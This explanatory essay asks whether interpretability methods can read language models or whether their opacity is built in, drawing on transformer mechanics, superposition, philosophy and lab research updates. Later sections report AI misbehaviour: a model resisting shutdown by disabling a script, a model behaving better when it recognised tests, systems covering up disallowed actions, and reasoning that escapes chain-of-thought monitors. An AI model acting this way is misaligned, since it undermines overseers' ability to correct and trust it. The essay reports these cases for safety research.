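# Can probing and prompting make language models interpretable, or is their opacity architectural?

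## What there is to read inside a language model, and what opacity means

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers design the network's layout and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which it turns a question into an answer. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, and whatever rules the network follows lie in those weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They consider this gap a safety problem because a behavioural test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

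Researchers disagree about whether the gap can close. Some think the network's activity is readable but the tools for reading it are still immature. Others think the opacity comes from how neural networks represent things, so better tools will not remove it.

### One prompt, step by step

A competent language model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model first splits the text into about ten tokens, which are words and word fragments from its fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a learned vector, which is a list of numbers. Gaperon, for example, a model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

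Gaperon is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and carries it up through the layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention step and once from a small feed-forward network, the MLP:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have written. (The formula leaves out a rescaling that takes place before each step.)

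Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. The head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into proportions that sum to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream. This lets a head at "is" bring in information from "Dallas" and "capital". Heads cannot use later positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

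The MLP works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes in its account of the architecture. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each of these through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The original transformer used a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the longer list are the neurons, and the number that each one holds for a given input is its activation. (The word "activation" also covers the other numbers computed along the way, including the residual stream.)

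After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system then samples a token using these probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again.

Anyone who has the weights can see all of this. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, the ten tokens of the Dallas prompt produce about 1.3 million residual-stream values, and a short program can save every one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream of a standard transformer is the only channel through which its components communicate across layers and positions. Some companies keep their models secret, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding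 in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. But OpenAI's own engineers can save every number too, and they still face the problem people mean when they call these models opaque.

The engineers lack an explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, observe that one could write out a whole model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that the result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given case. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's researchers produced a more explanatory account of how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this prompt. In their account, the network derives "Texas" from "Dallas", then combines "Texas" with a tendency to name a capital, and so arrives at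 "Austin". To get such an account from the raw numbers, one has to know which patterns of activity stand for Texas and whether those patterns have the effects that the account attributes to them.

The second condition requires a causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation and watching the output. Given the prompt "the opposite of small is", the model would normally answer "large". When the same researchers replaced the values that stood for "antonym" with values that stood for "synonym", it answered "little".

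### Probing and prompting

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network registers that a text is about Texas. The researcher runs several thousand prompts through the model, some about Texas and some not, saves the vector at a chosen layer and position each time, and fits a classifier to the vectors and their labels. The classifier is usually linear, which means it learns one weight for each of the vector's 4,096 numbers, adds up the weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. If it also succeeds on prompts that were not in its training data, the property is decodable at that layer. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. However, the network does not necessarily use a property that a probe can decode. Millière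 and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not represent the word.

Prompting needs no access to the weights. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), or to describe itself. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so written intermediate steps can be part of the computation. But each token is a single choice from the vocabulary, computed from a vector of thousands of numbers, and most of the information in that vector may never appear in the text. Next-token prediction does not require the written reasons to match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call such a match faithfulness. People who use models to interpret themselves rely on the idea that, with the right elicitation, a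 model can draw on internal variables that outside methods do not reliably recover. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list this idea as a hypothesis, which they call privileged access.

### Local and distributed codes

Both methods would be easier if each neuron represented one entity, an arrangement that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many entities. Every connection helps store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular item is stored. This overlap helps the network generalize. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same neurons, so the network's predictions about gorillas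 change too.

The word "distributed" can describe two different kinds of code, however. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), a later note with the same title, distinguishes them using an example with four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code uses eight, one per colour and one per shape, and a red square activates two of them. A dense code uses only four neurons and gives each combination its own on-off pattern, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers. The compositional code is distributed but still easy to read, because its parts have separate meanings. In the dense code, a linear probe cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes. A linear probe can find "red" in the local code by adding up the four neurons for red things, although no part of that code represents redness as such.

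The dense code is an extreme case of superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions. In a milder case, an activation is a point in a plane, so it has two numbers, and three concepts A, B and C each have an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. The activation is the sum of the active concepts' arrows. A concept's reading is the dot product of the activation with that concept's arrow. Two arrows at 120 degrees have a dot product of −0.5, which gives the following readings.

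| Active concepts | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is active, a ReLU makes the reading exact by setting the negative values to zero. When two are active, each reads at half strength, but a person who looks at all three readings together can still work out which two they are, provided that concepts are simply on or off. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were. No instrument can recover the difference from that vector. The later layers of the network can't either, because they receive the same vector, so in this case the reader misses nothing that the network could have used.

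The cancellation matters less when concepts rarely occur together, so crowding does little harm if each concept is seldom active. Suppose each of the three is active half the time, independently of the others. Two or more are then active on half of all inputs, and all three on one input in eight. If each is instead active one time in twenty, two or more coincide on fewer than one input in a hundred, and all three on one in 8,000.

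Networks can learn this trade-off through training alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones at oblique angles, which caused some interference between them. A version without the final ReLU never benefited from storing more features than it had dimensions. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the triangle from the example.

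Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones. In language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is what superposition would produce. But Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large models as unproven, since such neurons can also arise when a network has room for every feature. ReLU and similar functions act on each MLP neuron separately, which gives a neuron at least a chance of meaning something by itself. No operation singles out the individual numbers of the residual stream in this way. One could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. The 2,000th number in the stream may therefore mean nothing by itself, so researchers look for directions in the stream instead.

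### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers of science discussed opaque computation before language models existed, mostly in connection with simulations. The standard definitions come from Paul Humphreys, and San Pedro presents them together in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys thought computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex to follow. San Pedro adds that opacity comes in degrees, so a process may become less opaque without ever becoming transparent.

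*On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, applies the idea to current language models, saying that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time. That is true, but speed is probably the wrong thing to worry about. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel replies to Humphreys that even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow, and that a programmer can study the logs afterwards.

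Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including its hardware and input data. A system can have any one of them without the others. Creel's discussion of neural networks fits the Dallas prompt closely. Someone with the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response and predict the output, and still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. The network lacks functional transparency, but only for the algorithm it has learned, since engineers know the learning procedure well.

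Creel also warns that a person may follow a program from one input to one output and still not understand the rest of the program. Interpretability researchers have met this problem in practice. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference a central obstacle to moving from explaining a single example to understanding the model in general.

People often confuse two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. For example, explaining why "Dallas" leads to "Austin" is a question about inference, while finding the documents that produced this link is a question about training. Probes and chains of thought address inference. The words "upon inspection"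 matter because someone with the right tools may be able to explain a network that people cannot understand just by looking at its weights.

### Three meanings of "architectural"

Whether tools can help depends partly on the source of the opacity. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who face them. Humphreys defines it in relation to a knower. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not come from the limits of the person looking. Calling a language model's opacity architectural is a claim of this kind. It means that the opacity follows from how the network represents and computes, and that better tools would not remove it. People who call opacity architectural may mean any of three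 things.

They may mean that every distributed code is opaque. If so, a small network would be as opaque as a large one, and a change of design would help only if it eliminated distributed codes. Olah's compositional code counts against the claim in its plainest form, since it is both distributed and readable. A defender would have to show that the codes networks actually learn are of a less readable kind.

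Barez and colleagues make a narrower claim about transformers as engineers now train them. They attribute superposition to "architectural permissiveness", meaning that nothing in the usual design stops training from packing in more features than there are neurons. On this reading, transformers are opaque but don't have to be. A network with different constraints, such as a limit on how many neurons can be active at once, might be far easier to read, though it might also perform somewhat worse.

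Opacity may instead come from size. Even when anyone could understand each step of a program, checking every step by hand can take more than a human lifetime, as Creel remarks of long computations. A language model would still be opaque in this way if it used a perfectly local code, with one labelled neuron for every concept, because it would have too many neurons and connections for a person to hold in mind. This is also the kind of opacity that automation has the best chance of reducing, if software can condense the labelled parts into summaries short enough for a person to check.

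## The view that language models can be read

People who think language models can be read don't dispute that a model is too large for anyone to check weight by weight. They think that a much shorter account of what it does exists, and that researchers can find it with the access they already have. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can record every activation and change any of them.
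2. Later layers read earlier ones through matrix multiplication, so information that the model uses should often be available to a linear reader.
3. Training favours general solutions, and a general solution has a description shorter than the list of cases it covers.
4. People can understand most of the descriptions that matter, given enough time and good explanations.

Therefore researchers can explain most of what matters in a model's behaviour, and whatever they still can't read reflects the state of their tools.

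The argument that language models can be read starts from a level of access that few other sciences have. Researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to the position of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body. It lets researchers test explanations, but they still have to come up with them.

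### Why a linear reader should often work

An MLP neuron's response depends on the dot product w·h, where h is the residual stream and w is the neuron's weights. Attention heads also compute their queries, keys and values from dot products, and a linear probe computes its output from one too. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 responds to texts about Texas and no others. Then w·h must be high for texts about Texas and low for the rest, so the neuron's weights are a working probe for Texas. A researcher who doesn't know which neuron this is can still train a probe on the same residual stream and expect it to succeed.

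The premise says "often" because several neurons together can extract information that no single one could. Let x and y be two numbers in the stream, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the model needs to know whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum with a threshold can separate (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). An MLP with two ReLU neurons can do it by computing

ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1)

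which equals 1 when exactly one of the numbers is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on the incoming stream would fail here, although the model uses the information. A probe on the stream one layer later would succeed, because the MLP has by then written the answer there as a single number. So a failed probe at one layer is weak evidence that a property is unreadable. Nor does a successful probe prove that the model uses the property, since the premise runs only from use to availability.

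The linear representation hypothesis is a stronger claim. It holds that models encode concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1 that stands for one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the current input. The reading for concept j is then

dⱼ·h ≈ aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ) over all other concepts i

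The sum at the end is interference. It was severe for three arrows in a plane, where every other active concept contributed −0.5. In 4,096 dimensions there is much more room. Two directions picked at random typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in size. If 100 other concepts are active at full strength, their contributions partly cancel, and the total interference is typically around √100/64, or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A model could therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions and still leave each one readable. (Real directions are not random. Related concepts may lie close together and interfere more.)

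If the hypothesis is true, changing a concept is as easy as reading it. Adding a multiple of dⱼ to the activation should make the model behave as if the concept were present, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. Researchers call this steering, and they call the vector they add or subtract a steering vector.

The hypothesis ranges from the claim that some important concepts are directions to the claim that all of them are. The argument from matrix multiplication supports only the weaker claim. It also doesn't help find directions that nobody has thought to look for, and neither do probes, because training one takes labelled examples. To find these directions, researchers built sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a sparse autoencoder assumes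 that features are sparse and linear. The features it finds are therefore poor evidence for that assumption.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Their argument rests on generalisation and does not depend on linear directions. They argue that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that regularities make a short description possible. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions can run to any length, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it.

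A network could in principle memorise the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. If it learned to add digits and carry instead, one short procedure would cover every pair and would also work on three-digit numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *ur-explanation* for the ideal account of the structures a network has learned and how it computes with them.

This gives them a standard for judging explanations. A model might complete the Dallas prompt by way of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Descriptions of both routes predict the same output, so both are behaviourally faithful. An explanation is explanatorily faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Under this definition, there is a fact about which route the model took, and interpretability researchers can be wrong about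 it.

However, the appeal to generalisation covers only part of what a language model does. No rule yields the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so the model has to store it, along with a vast number of other facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. A full account of a language model would probably contain some elegant procedures and an enormous list of facts and rules of thumb. Even if each entry were easy to understand, the list could be too long to read, and the model would then be opaque because of its size.

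A short description may also be unintelligible. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, to get from compressible structure to human understanding. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, as well as notes, tools and good explanations.

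The principle would fail if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. These are concepts that matter to a model's computation but that no effort or translation could make comprehensible to people. People may lack many of a model's other concepts too, but could learn some of them with effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that advanced networks have few or no alien concepts. They take encouragement from the Church–Turing thesis, on which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and suggest that some intelligences may similarly be universal explainers.

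They present the principle as a conjecture for others to formalise and prove. They give no argument that it is true, and have yet to define the class of systems it applies to. They also say that if even the weak form is false, the field faces "unassailable roadblocks". The premise that people can understand what they find is therefore indispensable, but it is also the least supported of the four.

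### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, which it writes before it acts. The position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, bases this argument on a limit in the transformer's design.

A language model processes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Attention lets a position use what earlier positions have computed, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input.

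Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before and uses a full layer. A 32-layer model can do at most 32 of them in one pass, so it needs at least four passes and has to carry its work between them as text at least three times. A chain of reasoning can stay entirely inside the network only if it is short.

This result is stronger on where the information must go than on what a reader will learn from it. Three tokens are hardly an account of 100 steps. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, each token carries at most 17 bits, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise what those bits mean. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail: the text may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain that information in a form readers can't follow, or the monitor may misjudge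 a clear text. The limit on serial computation helps only with the first, and only when the task is long enough. The same paper reports that training models explicitly for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had degraded, but how well the gains survive further training is still unknown.

A developer who relies on the argument therefore has to know how much the model can do without writing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explicitly requires developers to establish that their models cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone. Developers would also have to keep the basic design, because a model that passed whole vectors from its top layer back to its bottom layer could reason at length without writing anything.

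### A complete account or a useful reading

The claim that language models can be read has an ambitious version and a modest one. In the ambitious version, researchers will eventually understand a model more or less completely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the aim in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* as an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". His evidence included the tracing of the Dallas example and the more than 30 million features that Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He also thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those features are at most 3% of the total.

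Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Neither target requires a complete account of how a model works. The checkup Amodei describes would need only a high probability of catching problems such as a tendency to deceive. He also worried that interpretability might come too late, since he thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

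On the modest version, a partial reading is enough if it serves a particular purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), giving up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Their leading example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but this one direction was enough to make the test informative again. Such interventions can have side effects,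 however, and Nanda and colleagues regard ruling these out as a core difficulty.

Another of their examples required no access to the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there because reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt had answered the question.

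Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming and awareness of being tested, so researchers could check their methods against real problems. The ambitious work had also disappointed them. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and predicted that classifiers built on the resulting features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction was mostly false. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had in mind, but do worse than simple probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

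Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Its main focus had been a long-term effort to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and researchers needed to find out why. The team also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

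### Whether the laboratories have conceded

These changes could be read as an admission that the models are opaque by nature. Nanda has come close to such an admission about the field's most ambitious vision. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks that vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

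However, only some of the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues list concern representation. Superposition does, especially when a concept is spread across layers. The errors that sparse autoencoders make in rebuilding activations may too, and the team sees no sign of these errors going away. The other obstacles could all arise even in a network with a perfectly local code. One is self-repair. When a researcher disables one component, others can make up for the loss, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the component did. Another is that modern systems take many turns and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace. The last is that designs built to be interpretable cost too much to use at the frontier.

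Much of the reasoning is about time. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years and give extra weight to the next two to five. They say they can't rule out success at more ambitious goals, and they regard reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Anthropic's reasons are also mostly about urgent work. A laboratory could believe models are fully readable in principle and still make the same choice.

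Reactions to DeepMind's announcement were divided. In the comments, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for writing the post, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the field for letting the approach dominate for years. Another commenter objected that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from important science, and complained that much of AI safety research seems to have given up on deep understanding. Some researchers still pursue the ambitious version. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons are legible. Work on the modest version has also produced new tools. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to turn activations into text.

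At most, the laboratories have conceded that complete understanding is too far off to plan around. Their evidence does not show that it is impossible, and they have not conceded that it is. Their successes don't refute the opposing view either, since someone could think that most of a network is permanently unreadable and still expect to find a usable direction for "this is a test".

### What would count against each version

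The ambitious version of this view predicts that the unexplained part of a model will shrink as tools improve and budgets grow. It would count against this version if that part stopped shrinking and removing it still changed what the model does. An error that persists in one method, such as the sparse autoencoder, is weaker evidence because the method may be at fault.

Alien concepts would be more direct evidence. An example would be a pattern of activity that has a large and repeatable effect on a model's output, but whose occurrence well-trained people cannot predict even with the best available explanations. An optimist could always reply that a better explanation would help. Until someone defines how much of a model's behaviour counts as "most", it will be hard to say how many such cases would refute even the weak form of Explanatory Optimism. Amodei's forecast is easier to test. If no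 reliable checkup for advanced models exists by 2035, his forecast will have been wrong, although models might still be readable with more time.

The modest version has to be tested separately for each purpose. A reading that works on today's test cases should also work on new models and in natural settings, and it should do better than methods that take less effort. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. One such failure would discredit only that detector, but if most readings failed in this way when mistakes had real consequences, the modest version would be wrong too.

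An ordinary transformer can take only a limited number of serial steps in a single pass. This limit is a matter of arithmetic, so no experiment will overturn it, but it is uncertain how many steps dangerous tasks take. If a model could work out a serious act of sabotage within a single pass, a monitor reading its chain of thought might find no sign of it.

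## The view that opacity follows from distributed representation

People who consider opacity architectural agree that researchers can record every activation in a model, but they doubt that the recording divides into parts with separate meanings. This view comes from connectionism, a research programme that modelled the mind as a network of simple units, and from philosophers who asked what such networks would imply about belief. Newer arguments reach similar conclusions about language models, but several rest on size or complexity rather than on how the network represents things.

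### What the connectionists claimed

The founding text makes a weaker claim than the view that grew out of it. Hinton and colleagues held that a stored pattern exists nowhere in the network while it is inactive, and that the connections re-create it when needed. But they saw distributed representations as a way to build older schemes out of neuron-like units, not as an alternative to them. One such scheme is the semantic network, which stores knowledge as labelled nodes and links. On this view, a description in the older terms would be approximately right, though it might capture only the coarse features of what the network does. They also expected a large system to have separate modules for very different things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed code inside each module.

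In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that the variables in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A word therefore need not have a fixed symbol inside the network. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of "coffee", which would produce slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Someone looking for the coffee pattern would instead find a family of similar patterns.

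According to *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the behaviour of networks can be explained, and the explanations resemble those of the physical sciences. Smolensky compared connectionist models to quantum mechanics and the older symbolic models to classical mechanics. Engineers still build bridges with classical mechanics, so the comparison leaves room for a symbolic account that is inexact but good enough for many purposes.

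### A network without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew the more radical conclusion that if human memory works like a certain kind of distributed network, there are no such things as beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues used the term propositional modularity for the common-sense assumptions that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can have effects of its own. On this view, a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose a butler claims that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and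 concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

They then trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 propositions as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was encoded as a string of 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs" was 11000011, for example, and "have fur" was 00001111. Ten of the propositions were true, such as "Cats have paws", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

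A network of this shape has 73 adjustable numbers: 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants added to the units' totals. Many of these numbers contribute to every answer, and each helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" played a part in a given answer. They also trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not identify any part of it as the added proposition. This comparison is weak evidence unless both networks started from the same random weights, because networks with different starting weights usually differ throughout, even when they learn the same facts.

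Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps, which amount to this:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly cause anything in the network's computation.
3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do cause particular thoughts and actions.
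4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this sort, common-sense psychology is false.

The first two steps matter for interpretability because a lie detector that reads activations has to find a state that represents what the model takes to be true. It can't do this if language models have no such states.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim and took no position on whether the mind is such a network. They admitted that they could not rule out a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. For example, a word processor can scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the addresses can delete that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was up to their critics to show that networks contain anything similar.

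### Beliefs as regions and directions

Egan accepts the first step for many networks but denies that the second follows from it, because a representation spread over many units can still have effects. She compares such a representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single item with its own effects even though the complex of chemicals that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple distributed network, described by Forster and Saidel, that can gain or lose a single representation. This is a small-scale version of the discovery that Ramsey and colleagues said would damage their case.

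Other critics looked for the separate states in patterns of activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Clark argues similarly in *Dealing in Futures* that if a network devotes one region of its activation space to representing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, it is hard to see why that region would not correspond to that belief.

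Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last longer than patterns of activity. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, however, that one pattern can represent many concepts at once. Suppose a language model worked through the butler's alibi, and its activations contained one direction for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train. A researcher could subtract each direction in turn and see whether the model still concluded that the butler was lying. (If either fact alone were enough, the researcher would have to subtract both to see any change.) Replacing "antonym" with "synonym" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was an experiment of this kind. In a network with such directions, it does make sense to ask which belief led to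 the model's conclusion.

Directions in the activations don't show how a network stores a belief that it is not using. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed that a system has tacit knowledge of a fact only if a common internal cause handles all the inputs that concern that fact. He thought distributed networks would fail this test because the pattern for a word like "coffee" shifts with its context. Budding argues that language models can pass it, based partly on an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's answers to other prompts then changed to match. One answer, for example, described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had memorised its answer to each prompt separately, the edit would have changed only one answer. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. To match the case of Henry's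 keys, an edit would also have to leave unrelated facts unchanged.

Clark doubted that familiar beliefs would have their own regions in a single network. He saw belief as a property of a whole creature with many skills, which might depend on several networks doing unfamiliar jobs. Common-sense psychology would survive on this account, but a lie detector might still have no single state to read.

Researchers can investigate whether a candidate state counts as a belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes Levinstein and Herrmann's requirement that the model use the state, so that it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Levinstein and Herrmann later treated being a belief as a matter of degree. Knowing that a code is distributed does not tell researchers whether any of its states meet this requirement, because that depends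 on what training has produced.

### Complexity and compression

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the most prominent recent case against reverse-engineering language models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They make little use of these older arguments.

The first argument for this view is that large AI models are complex systems, which scientists rarely explain from the smallest parts upward. A complex system has a huge number of parts with many weak interactions, and it has properties that a few of those parts alone would not have. Meteorologists, for instance, do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. By the same reasoning, researchers should not expect to explain large AI models by tracing neurons and circuits.

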